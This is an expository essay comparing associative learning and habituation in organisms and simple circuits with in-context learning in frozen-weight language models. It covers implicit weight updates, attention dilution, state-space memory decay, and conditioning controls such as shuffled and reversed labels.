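### Selecting a response or acquiring one

The circuit may do too little to count as learning. After one negative signal for eating the first food, it also changes its response to the second, which it has not yet tried in the new environment. Both sets of responses evolved beforehand, and experience only selects between them. Phattanasri and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that many textbook cases of associative learning involve just as few choices. With three foods there would be eight sets of responses, and it is unclear how many would be enough for the selection to count as learning.

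Later work removed the short list of choices. In *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer (2008) evolved networks without synaptic plasticity to associate food with any temperature in a continuous range. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) required a simulated animal with fixed weights to search for its food and relearn the association during its life.

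The closest precedent for language models is older. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained a recurrent network of 5,373 weights on sequences of examples. Each sequence came from a different quadratic function of two variables, with six randomly chosen coefficients:

$$a x_1^2 + b x_2^2 + c x_1 x_2 + d x_1 + e x_2 + f .$$

At each step the network received a new pair of values and the correct answer for the previous pair, and had to give the answer for the new one. The correct answer came a step late because the network could otherwise have copied it. Training adjusted the weights to make errors fall as quickly as possible within each sequence. The trained network could approximate a new quadratic function after 35 examples. In a simpler test with logical functions, its error jumped whenever the function changed and fell again after a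 few examples.

Hochreiter and colleagues describe the trained network as running its own learning algorithm. The weights store the algorithm, while the network's activity stores information about the current function. They reset this activity after each sequence, which is equivalent to clearing a context.

The network learned how to handle quadratics during training, but it could get the coefficients of a new function only from the examples. This counts against the objection that the real learning happened during training. Similarly, evolution gave the simulated animal two sets of responses, but not the information about which food was edible at the time.

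### Weights made of molecules

Researchers have also looked for this kind of learning in models of gene regulation, where the product of one gene can raise or lower the activity of another. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022), Biswas and colleagues tested 35 models of biological networks for memory, habituation and sensitization, training them by stimulation alone. Any three parts of a network can serve as the effective stimulus, the neutral stimulus and the response, so a network of $N$ parts offers $N(N-1)(N-2)$ combinations, or 720 for ten parts. With so many combinations, some could resemble learning by chance, so the 500 random networks they also tested are an important comparison.

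*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* proposes a gene circuit in which state and parameter are hard to tell apart. Each of two inputs has its own "weight" molecule and can switch on the output only if enough of that molecule is present. At first, the cell has only the effective input's weight molecule. If the neutral input arrives while the cell is producing the output, the cell also makes the neutral input's weight molecule, and the neutral input can later switch on the output by itself. The concentration of this molecule acts as a connection weight, but it is a state because it changes as the circuit runs, while the reaction rates stay fixed.

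Fixed reaction rates can also produce an advantage for spaced training, like the one Gelber reported in *Paramecium*. Pla-Mauri and Solé show that in a simplified version of one of their circuits, two equal pulses separated by a gap of any length produce a higher peak than one pulse of the same total duration.

If the behaviour in these cases is learning, the unstated premise that learning requires a change of parameters is false. A defender can keep the premise by making it part of the definition of learning, but then Stentor, as the two-state model describes it, doesn't learn either.

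Phattanasri and colleagues go further, suggesting that learning may not be a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how people classify things. There may be only changes in behaviour on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. Even if they are right, experimenters can still test whether a change depends on how two stimuli were paired.

### Context as a change of weights

A second reply to the argument from frozen weights is that context can have the same effect as changing the weights. In each layer of a transformer, the output of attention passes through a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. This network first multiplies its input by a weight matrix, $W$.

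Let $a$ be the output of attention for the last token when the model receives that token alone. With earlier text in the prompt, the output is different, say $a+\delta$. The feedforward layer then computes $W(a+\delta)$ instead of $Wa$. To get the same result without the earlier text, one needs a change in the weights, $\Delta W$, such that

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = W(a+\delta), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta .$$

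The following matrix has this property:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{because} \qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta\,\frac{a^{\mathsf T}a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = W\delta .$$

The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind. Dherin and colleagues prove that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the matrices that would work.

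For example, suppose that

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the context, the layer computes $W(a+\delta)=(7,2)$. Without it, the altered weights give $(W+\Delta W)a=(7,2)$ as well.

The result requires that $a$ is not zero, but it does not depend on how attention works internally. Each layer of a standard transformer also adds its input to its output, so the equivalence needs a second correction, to constants called biases. Every layer needs its own corrections. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, and the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context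 Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

The change also depends on the last token. Suppose that another token gives $(0,1)$ alone and $(1,1)$ with the context. The context should then add $(3,0)$ to the layer's result, but the $\Delta W$ above adds nothing. Each token needs its own correction to the original $W$. The computer never calculates these corrections when it runs the model, so the weights don't change and the second premise of the argument still holds.

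### Whether the equivalence shows learning

The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. An untrained network that receives gibberish also has an implicit weight update, but nobody would say it had learned anything. The equivalence alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned, because it only redescribes the computation.

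Dherin and colleagues also write the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, the usual method of training, in which each step changes the weights to reduce some measure of error. But as they point out, any series of additions to a matrix fits this description with a suitable choice of error measure. The equivalence also doesn't explain why some systems adapt better than others. It holds for recurrent networks too, but in their experiment, the updates in a transformer shrank towards zero as the context grew, while those in a recurrent network never settled.

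Two other results are more informative. When Dherin and colleagues chose the weights of a simplified transformer by hand, its implicit update matched one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the examples. This shows that a transformer can work this way, but not that trained transformers do. They also compared a trained transformer's implicit updates with ordinary training on the same examples. Error fell in a similar way under both, and the weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that the implicit update follows the task, though only for a small model and a simple kind of problem.

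The case for treating context as weights is clearest for linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the exponential and the normalisation. If the last token has query $q$ and value $v$, and the earlier tokens have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, the output is

$$v + \sum_i (k_i\cdot q)\,v_i = v + Mq, \qquad \text{where } M=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Every earlier token adds one term to $M$, and $M$ is the same for every query. Engineers would call $M$ a state because it starts at zero in each new context, but the layer multiplies the query by $M$ just as it would by a weight matrix.

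With ordinary attention, no single change to the weights reproduces the context's effect exactly for every token, but an approximate one can work well. In a one-layer transformer, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 queries at once. As they used more queries, the altered model came closer to reproducing the context's effect on queries outside that set.

Suppose an engineer permanently installs such a change and then clears the context. The model behaves almost as it did before, yet a defender of the argument has to say that it has learned now and had not learned a moment earlier. The main difference is that the new weights will survive the next time the context is cleared. The argument then depends on how long the change lasts rather than on whether it is in the weights.

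### How long the change must last

Domjan requires an "enduring" change and Lachman a "relatively stable" one, but neither phrase specifies how long the change must last. Retention in the cases described earlier ranges from under half a minute in the light-sensitive kidney cells to a reported month in *Mimosa*.

In a model, the change lasts as long as the software keeps the cache. Requiring a minimum duration therefore can't separate organisms from models in principle, because whoever runs the model can keep the cache long enough to meet any minimum.

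Researchers also have different ideas of what a lasting trace should be like. *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* (2003) contrasts the robotics pioneer Grey Walter, who thought of the trace as inherently dynamic, with connectionists, who more often imagine a sudden change that then stays fixed. By the connectionist standard, the cache is a better trace than Stentor's memory, because the cache's entries stay the same once the model has computed them.

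A resting Stentor forgets gradually through its own chemistry, and some of the change can remain. Clearing a model's context is an outside intervention that removes everything in it at once, which is more like taking away a store of information than like forgetting.

A system can have learned something even if what it stored can be erased. If a drug erased a rat's memory of a maze, the rat would still have learned the maze beforehand. Similarly, Phattanasri and colleagues reset their circuit's neurons to zero before each sequence of trials, but this doesn't affect what the circuit did during the sequence. If retention is a criterion for learning, it should concern how long a change lasts when nobody interferes with it.

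The argument from frozen weights does support a narrower conclusion, that experience cannot accumulate from one context to the next. A Stentor tapped again an hour or more after a first series of taps still benefits from that series. A frozen model that has completed the foo/bar task in ten separate contexts is no better at it in the eleventh, although experience does accumulate within each context. If learning means improvement over the whole period in which a system is in use, the frozen model doesn't learn. But the answer then depends on whether the model's lifetime is one context or its whole period of use.

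### Slime trails and other external stores

A system can also use a lasting record outside itself, as *Physarum* does with its slime trail. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes a 2012 test of this by Reid and colleagues, who placed a U-shaped trap between a slime mould and a source of glucose. The glucose spread through the dish, so the most direct route towards it led into the trap, and the slime mould had to leave that route to get out. Avoiding its own trail would help it escape, but not on a dish that the researchers had already coated with slime.

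Other slime moulds respond to the trail too, so the record isn't private to the organism that made it. They avoid ground explored by a starved or stressed slime mould of the same strain, but are attracted to ground explored by a well-fed one. Strong signs of food can override their avoidance.

Some philosophers would still count the trail as part of the slime mould's memory. Sims and Kiverstein argued in 2022 that the trail is a case of extended cognition, in which something outside an organism's body forms part of its cognitive processes. On this view, the argument's first premise needs revising, because the lasting change needn't be inside the learner's body.

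The slime mould's trail is better evidence of memory than of learning. The mould may always follow the same rule of avoiding slime unless there is a good reason not to. The trail changes where the mould goes under that rule, but not how it responds to fresh ground. The examples in a foo/bar prompt are stronger evidence of learning because they change how the model labels new sentences.

For a language model, the closest equivalent of the trail is a file of saved notes, which another model could also use. Clearing the context while keeping the notes is like moving a slime mould to a clean dish. The slime mould can no longer use its trail, but the trail is still on the old dish, and the slime mould can use it again if returned there.

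## Habituation criteria applied to frozen-weight models

To test whether a language model habituates, an experimenter must first decide what counts as a stimulus, a response, an interval and a rest. For Stentor these are a tap, a contraction, a minute or so, and an hour or more without taps. A model has no obvious equivalent of any of them, and some ways of defining them determine the result in advance.

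### Translating the experiment

The stimulus can be any fixed text, such as a word or sentence, that the experimenter repeats in the prompt. The response can be the probability the model assigns to a particular output at a particular point. The experimenter can read this probability directly using software, but has to estimate a cell's probability of contracting.

The choice of output matters more, because the same run can show a growing response or a shrinking one depending on what the experimenter measures. Studies of repetition often measure the probability of the repeated word, which may rise as the copies accumulate. They could also measure surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the next word. If the probability of another copy rises from 0.1 to 0.9, surprise falls from 2.3 to 0.1. Surprise is the closer analogue of a startle, but a trivial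 program that always predicts a repeat of the last word would pass the same test. A response that doesn't copy the stimulus, such as answering "yes" when asked whether an event needs attention, would be more convincing.

Because waiting has no effect on a transformer, an interval has to be a stretch of other text between repeats, and a rest has to be a longer stretch after them. If the experimenter merely leaves out some pulses, as in the formal test of recovery, nothing enters the prompt and the next copy is simply the next item in the series:

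$$y_{\text{after an empty rest}} = y[k+1] \le y[k].$$

Only inserted text could restore the response, and inserted text is itself a stimulus.

Smart and colleagues describe a similar problem with electronic materials. Nickel oxide responds less and less to pulses of hydrogen. Withholding the hydrogen doesn't restore the response within the time of the experiment, but a pulse of ozone does. When the pulses are electrical, the same material returns to its starting resistance by itself. A transformer resembles the first case because its response can't recover without further input. Researchers can try several kinds of filler text to see whether the content matters. If the response returns by about the same amount whatever the filler says, it is reasonable to treat the filler as rest. If only some fillers restore the response, the effect of their content is more like dishabituation.

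Clearing the context resets the model rather than letting it recover, much like replacing a habituated Stentor with a cell that has never been tapped. A second series of stimuli must then produce exactly the same responses as the first, so potentiation is impossible.

### Attention and fading memory

Recovery in the minimal model depends on fading memory, which Smart and colleagues argue transformers lack. In the strict sense, a system has fading memory if two input histories that closely match in the recent past produce nearly the same output, no matter how much they differed earlier. Attention doesn't guarantee this, because an old token whose key matches the current query can contribute as much as a recent one.

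The claim concerns standard attention, which engineers often modify. Some transformers penalise distant tokens, and others use a sliding window that drops tokens beyond a certain age. A sliding window makes a model forget abruptly, because a token has its full effect until it leaves the window.

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, have a state that can decay. Instead of a growing cache they keep a memory $h$ of fixed size, which each token updates:

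$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t).$$

Here $b_t(x_t)$ is the current token's input to the memory, $\Delta_t$ scales that input, and the entries of $A_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory is kept. This is a discrete version of the memory equation in the minimal model. If an entry stays at 0.9, 35% of a token's trace remains after ten more tokens, and 0.5% after fifty.

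Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that in such a layer a token's influence falls at least exponentially with distance. They also tested trained models on images fed in as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut the accuracy of Mamba, a state-space model, from 67% to 13%, while adding it to the first 32 cut accuracy only to 66%. A transformer showed the opposite bias, with accuracy falling from 58% to 54% when the noise was at the end and to 45% when it was at the beginning. In long documents, a Mamba-based language model was better at finding a planted sentence near the end than near the beginning, whereas a transformer did about equally well wherever the sentence was.

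The rate of decay can vary from token to token, however. Mamba-2 computes a separate multiplier for each token, and a multiplier close to 1 preserves nearly all of the state. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) blames oversized states for an "inability to forget". *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) notes that earlier studies showed when Mamba forgets but not what it forgets, especially in natural text.

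For a fading memory to produce habituation, it must also reduce the response when it is full, and the equation above does not require that. Smart and colleagues therefore treat state-space models as a separate use of fading memory, not as habituating circuits. The state also decays with each token, not with time, so leaving a state-space model idle has no more effect than leaving a transformer idle. Engineers tend to see the decay as a defect. Wang and colleagues propose fixing one entry of $A_t$ at 1 so that part of the state never fades, and this change improved the models' recall of distant tokens.

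### Decline through dilution

A transformer's response can still weaken as the prompt grows, because attention weights have to add up to 1. Suppose that one relevant item has an attention score of 5 and $n$ other items have a score of 0. The relevant item's weight is

$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5+n},$$

which is about 0.60 when $n$ is 100 and 0.13 when $n$ is 1,000. The relevant item and its score are the same in both cases, but it has more competitors.

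Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this must eventually happen whenever the scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no item can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. They measured $\delta$ in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, so the score of 5 in the example is realistic. But $\delta$ varied widely between attention heads, the units that compute attention in parallel within each layer. Its largest value in the smaller model was 14.8. An item that scored 14.8 higher than each of a million others would still have 72% of the weight.

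An item needs a lead of $\ln n$ over $n$ others to keep half of the weight, which is 4.6 for 100 others and 6.9 for 1,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth. Dilution is a property of ordinary attention, and not every transformer has it. The same paper describes an alternative that gives low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero, and *DashAttention* (2026) shows that keeping only the $k$ highest scores also limits how far attention can spread. If the head in the example kept only its ten highest scores, the relevant item would have 94% of the weight however long the prompt was.

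A decline caused by dilution resembles overload more than habituation, because it depends on the amount of other text, not on repetition. A specificity test with an equally strong second stimulus should distinguish overload from habituation, since only overload should weaken both responses equally. A second control replaces the repeats with the same amount of varied text, and if the response declines just as much, repetition wasn't the cause.

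### What repeated words do

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment to a habituation test. Each prompt began with one to 30 copies of a common noun. In the adjacent condition, Wang measured the probability of the same noun immediately after the copies. In the displaced condition, the opening of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", came between the copies and the measurement.

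Next to the block, which Wang tested in only three models, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies. At the displaced position, tested in 13 models, the probability typically rose at first and then fell. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after 30. The adjacent result is a useful control for fatigue because it shows that the copies hadn't destroyed the models' ability to produce the word.

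Wang's main statistic makes the decline look more universal than it is. For each word, it measures how far the probability after 30 copies lies below the highest probability at any number of copies tested, including 30. This difference can't be negative, so almost any unevenness in the curves produces a positive average. All 13 models had a positive average, including a SmolLM2 model whose average curve never fell. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 began to fall before 30 copies. The effect also persisted with sentence openings that called for the repeated word, so it isn't just a preference for mentioning something new.

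It is less clear that repetition causes the decline. Wang replaced the 30 copies of the noun with random words, words of related meaning or 30 copies of "table", and the noun's probability was far lower than after 30 copies of the noun. This shows that the noun has to be in the prompt, but not what the later copies do, because the replacements removed the early copies too. A better control would keep three copies of the noun and add 27 different words. If the probability fell as much as it does with 30 copies, the extra length would be enough to explain the decline.

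Simple dilution is an unlikely explanation, however. In the worked example, a single copy among 1,000 other items has 13% of the attention weight. Thirty copies with the same score have 82% between them, though only 2.7% each. In three of the four models examined for attention, Wang found that each copy received less as the number of copies grew, while the block as a whole received more. In one, the block's share rose from 11% with three copies to 47% with 30. The noun became less probable even as its copies together gained attention, so something later in the computation must have offset their effect. Wang's measurements are correlational and don't identify it.

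Other work finds that models respond more strongly as text repeats. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and always took the most probable next token. The text fell into a loop in 82% of cases. The next token became more probable with each pass through the loop, and the same happened when the prompt already contained the looping phrase twice. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) locates units that are more active after repetition begins than before. These results look more like sensitization than habituation, although a model in a loop is also producing its own stimulus.

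Mahaut and Franzon also found attention heads that favoured breaking the loop. When the prompt presented the phrase twice, these heads grew in number and strength with each cycle, yet the loop continued. This loosely resembles the opposing processes in dual-process theory, but nobody has shown that these heads cause the decline that Wang found at displaced positions.

### Repetition without limit

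A habituating response should level off. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, prove that a transformer's output levels off when part of its prompt repeats indefinitely. Their experiments used prompts with a question, then up to 1,000 copies of a statement asserting an answer, then a cue to respond.

The proof concerns transformers that mark word order by rotating queries and keys, a common method. With this method, the score between the final cue and a given word in the statement oscillates with distance instead of growing or shrinking steadily. As the number of copies increases, the average of these oscillations approaches a constant, and so does the first layer's output. The next layer also receives almost identical inputs from the copies, so the same argument applies to it and to every later layer. The proof assumes an unlimited context window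 and internal values that stay within fixed bounds.

Six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters behaved roughly as predicted. After 1,000 repeats of an assertion, at least 87% of layers had settled by the loosest of three standards. By the strictest, the share ranged from 34% to 95%, depending on the model and the questions. Some answers switched to the asserted one almost at once, some switched late, and others never switched. Hu and colleagues conclude that a repeated assertion does not act as accumulating evidence. In the foo/bar task, by contrast, each new example was a different sentence, and accuracy kept improving.

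They also say the limit depends on the question. Taken literally, though, the proof suggests that only the repeated statement and the final cue should matter in the limit, because a question of fixed length gets a smaller and smaller share of attention as the copies multiply. The repeated statement can still assert different answers for different questions, and 1,000 repeats may be too few to make the question's own effect negligible.

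For habituation, the result establishes the levelling off that Wang's 30 copies were too few to show. The proof covers any fixed text after the repeats, including a displaced sentence opening, but it doesn't establish whether the response settles above or below its starting level.

### The hallmarks for models

The marks below are for transformers. "Undefined" means that the hallmark has no clear meaning for repeated words until someone supplies one.

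| Hallmark | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declining response | Met at displaced positions, failed at adjacent ones | The probability falls only after an early rise |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | Failed for waiting, untested for filler text | Waiting changes nothing, and Wang did not vary the amount of text after the repeats |
| 3. Potentiation | Untested | It requires a second series after recovery |
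| 4. Frequency sensitivity | Untested | Wang's copies had no other text between them |
| 5. Intensity sensitivity | Undefined | A word has no agreed strength |
| 6. Subliminal accumulation | Untested | The output levels off, but nobody has measured recovery afterwards |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | Untested | No second word with an equal starting response |
| 8. Dishabituation | Untested | No strong stimulus followed by the original one |
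| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | Untested | It requires hallmark 8 |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Undefined | The cache lasts as long as someone keeps it |

Crediting the model with the first hallmark is lenient, because the displaced response rises at the start and the formal criterion forbids any rise. But sensitization can cause an early rise in animals too, so rejecting a model for it would be too strict. Even so, a transformer has so far shown at most one of the two hallmarks that Smart and colleagues consider necessary. Whether it habituates depends on whether the response recovers after filler text.

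State-space models are more likely to recover, because their state can decay during the filler. But all 13 of Wang's models were transformers, so the first step would be to test whether a state-space model's response declines at all.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

One experiment could test most of the missing hallmarks. The prompt would list events from an invented machine, such as "the brask moved by 3 units", and end with a question about whether the latest event needs attention. The measured response would be the probability the model assigns to "yes". The log would leave out earlier answers so that the model couldn't copy them. The words are invented because the training text surely contains stories about people who ignore repeated alarms, and a familiar alarm might make the model imitate them. The number of units measures each stimulus's strength independently of the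 response, so hallmark 5 could be tested.

The experimenter would first measure the response after 0, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 earlier copies of the same event. If it declined, these comparisons would separate habituation from overload:

| Comparison | If overload caused the decline | If the model habituates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 different events before the test event, instead of 30 copies | An equal decline | A smaller decline |
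| After 30 copies, a new event that originally produced an equal response | An equally weak response | A stronger response |
| 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tokens of unrelated text before the next copy | The response stays low or falls further | The response returns |
| A strong event before the next copy, instead of equally long filler | No difference | A stronger response |

The third comparison is the most important because it tests a necessary hallmark and the two explanations predict opposite results. In the dilution example, another 1,000 unrelated items would reduce the relevant item's weight from 0.13 to 0.07. The fourth comparison also needs a group that receives the strong event without earlier repeats, to check for sensitization. Repeating the strong event would then test hallmark 9, and a second series after recovery would test potentiation.

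An advantage of models as subjects is that the experimenter can save the cache after the thirtieth copy and start every recovery test from that exact state. With Stentor, testing each delay requires different cells or another round of taps.

If the response did return after filler, the timing would help explain why. Attention to the old copies may suppress the response, and filler may restore it by diluting that attention. Suppose each copy has an attention score of 5, each filler token has a score of 0, and the response counts as recovered once the copies' combined share of attention falls to half. Thirty copies would need about 4,450 filler tokens, and 60 would need about 8,900. Extra repeats would therefore delay recovery even after the response had levelled off, which is hallmark 6.

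The same mechanism would fail the recovery half of hallmark 4, which requires the response to recover sooner after more frequent stimulation. If 10 filler tokens followed each of the 30 copies, the series would already contain 300 filler tokens, and recovery would take about 4,150 more. If 100 followed each copy, the series would already contain 3,000, and recovery would take about 1,450 more. A model that recovered sooner after frequent stimulation would need some further mechanism, perhaps with two stages like the paired units that Staddon proposed for animals.

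## Conditioning controls applied to in-context adaptation

The prompt in the foo/bar task resembles a conditioning session because it pairs sentences with labels. Experimenters can therefore use similar controls to check whether the pairing matters or exposure alone would have the same effect.

### Shuffling the labels

The closest equivalent of Rescorla's random control is to shuffle the labels among the examples. Suppose a prompt contains eight pleasant sentences labelled "foo" and eight unpleasant ones labelled "bar". After shuffling, the model still reads the same sentences, the same number of each label and the same arrows. Only the relation between sentence and label is gone. Contingency becomes

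$$\Delta P = P(\text{foo} \mid \text{pleasant}) - P(\text{foo} \mid \text{unpleasant}),$$

which is 1 for the original labels and averages 0 for shuffled ones. Reversing every label gives −1, which is as strong a relation as the original. Reversed labels are therefore a useful test but not a neutral control.

A single shuffle can leave some relation between sentences and labels by chance. With 16 labels, only 38% of shuffles have a contingency of exactly zero, and about 13% have one of at least 0.5 in either direction. An experimenter can discard the unbalanced shuffles or average over many. Shuffling the sentences and keeping the labels in their original order is also safer, because a model's answer can depend on which label came last. Testing the model without examples as well shows whether the pairs helped or the shuffling did harm.

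### An invented example

Suppose a prompt contains labeled, made-up words of two kinds, soft-sounding ones like "lomuba" and hard-sounding ones like "kitrek". The model then has to label new words of both kinds. All figures below are invented.

| Labels and model | Paired | Shuffled | Reversed, scored by the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| "round" and "spiky", model A | 90% | 88% | 85% |
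| "round" and "spiky", model B | 90% | 88% | 12% |

In the first row, the drop from 90% to 50% suggests that the model acquired the relation from the prompt. It could not have learned from its training text which sort of word was "foo".

A drop from 90% to 88% suggests that the model already knew the task. Its training text may have linked soft-sounding names with round things, so it may have needed the examples only to identify the task, or not at all. But with 100 test words per prompt, the true benefit from pairing could plausibly be as large as about 11 points.

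Reversing the labels can reveal an ability to learn from the pairs that shuffling misses. Models A and B look identical until the experimenter reverses the labels. Both were right 88% of the time without the pairs, which left little room for the pairs to improve the score. When the prompt calls soft-sounding words "spiky", model A follows the new rule and model B keeps following the old one. A score near 50% on reversed labels would be ambiguous, because the model might be guessing or might be following each rule about half the time.

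### Random labels in 2022

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) started this debate. It tested six language models, each with two methods of choosing an answer, on 26 datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. The prompt usually contained 16 examples. Replacing their correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

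Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with text from an unrelated source usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text and what answers to expect, which in conditioning terms is an effect of exposure.

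It is tempting to conclude that the models ignored the relation, but a model that took every label into account could produce the same result. Suppose that a model weighs the usual meaning of "positive" and "negative" against the reversed meaning, and that each label multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the meaning it fits. After $r$ labels that fit the usual meaning and $w$ that fit the reversed one, the odds are

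$$\frac{P(\text{usual})}{P(\text{reversed})} = O_0 \times 4^{\,r-w},$$

where $O_0$ is the starting odds. If training has set these at 10,000 to 1, then 16 random labels, half of each kind, leave them at 10,000 to 1. The model answers as it would have done anyway. With "foo" and "bar" the starting odds are even and stay even, so shuffling leaves the model guessing. Seven reversed labels are enough to tip the odds the other way from 10,000 to 1.

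A second test by Min and colleagues is therefore better evidence, because it used examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement that correct examples had given them. In the fourth, which tested the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on classification, scores fell by nearly 10 points. But when a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, wrong labels don't give a model that uses the pairs a consistent rule to follow. The clearest evidence that a model neglected the relation between inputs and labels comes from classification with MetaICL, a small model with extra training on in-context examples.

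Some models may also have seen the test datasets during training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples bring out memorised training data, and that the example texts without their labels do this most effectively. When prompts with examples outperformed prompts without them, performance correlated very strongly with memorisation. Memorisation is therefore another way that examples can help even when their labels are random. Using invented words avoids this problem.

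### Reversed labels and model size

In a 2023 experiment, Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples of each class and reversed the labels in steps from none to all. With two classes, reversing half of the labels is equivalent to assigning them at random. One large OpenAI model mostly followed reversed labels, but the GPT-3 models did not.

They also compared Google's PaLM models before and after instruction tuning, which is extra training on tasks phrased as instructions. With all labels reversed, accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31% in the original models but did not fall below chance in the tuned ones. Yet tuning improved performance when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, by 9.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter model. Tuning seems to have made the models better at using new labels and more attached to the meanings of familiar ones. A failure to follow reversed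 labels is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn from pairs.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities. In task recognition, the model works out from the examples which familiar task it faces and then relies on its training. The pairing makes no difference, so

$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big),$$

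where $x$ is the new input, $y$ its label, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the examples' inputs and labels. In task learning, the model acquires a new mapping from the pairs.

One study tested three families of models on 16 datasets with correct labels, with random labels, and with numbers or other symbols as labels. With random labels, which measured recognition, the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) scored about 10 points above guessing when given eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples made much difference. With symbols, which measured learning, performance rose steeply with model size and, in large models, with the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with symbols as with correct natural labels.

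Symbols can carry meanings too ("0" can suggest "negative"), so Pan and colleagues assigned them to classes at random for each prompt. A model that ignored the pairs would have scored at chance on average, so the comparison includes a random control.

They acknowledge that a model might succeed with symbols by mapping the pattern back to concepts from training, which they call an advanced form of task recognition. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that a model with fixed weights can learn tasks efficiently from examples, assuming that its training text is a mixture of those tasks, which are hidden. But they describe the process as more about identifying a task than learning it.

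The distinction between recognition and learning is weaker than it sounds when the labels are arbitrary. A model may already be able to separate pleasant from unpleasant sentences, but it has to get from the prompt that pleasant sentences are labeled "foo". Likewise, an animal in Pavlov's laboratory could hear the tone and taste the food before training, and training taught it the connection between them. Dismissing the symbol results as recognition requires assuming that a learner must also form the categories itself.

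*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), by Kossen and colleagues, concludes that models use the relation between inputs and labels and can learn truly novel tasks. It also finds that they differ from ordinary learning algorithms in two ways. Preferences from training persist however many contrary examples the prompt contains, and labels near the question affect the answer more than distant ones. The first finding shows the limits of the odds calculation, in which enough reversed labels always outweigh the preference from training. Both findings are consistent with the pairing of inputs and labels having an effect, which is what the conditioning controls test.

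Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities, recognition and learning, compete during training, and that in-context performance tends to be worse when the competition is stronger.

### Label bias as a counterpart of sensitization

Shocks can make an animal more reactive to any sound, an effect called sensitization. Similarly, labels in a prompt can make a model more likely to give those labels whatever the input. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes two such biases in GPT-3: majority-label bias, which favours the most frequent label in the prompt, and recency bias, which favours the label near the end. When three-quarters of the examples in one set were positive but the last was negative, GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Like sensitization, the recency effect weakens as the stimulus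 recedes, but it favours one particular response, whereas sensitization raises responsiveness in general.

A single example makes the effect of exposure easy to see, because one pair can't show how labels differ between classes. *Calibrate Before Use* reports that accuracy often drops when a prompt goes from no examples to one, because the model frequently repeats that example's label. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) finds that the choice of label still matters when newer models judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 11 of 15 model-dataset combinations, the models did best when the single example showed a sentence that did follow. Of the five models, only Mistral never showed this pattern.

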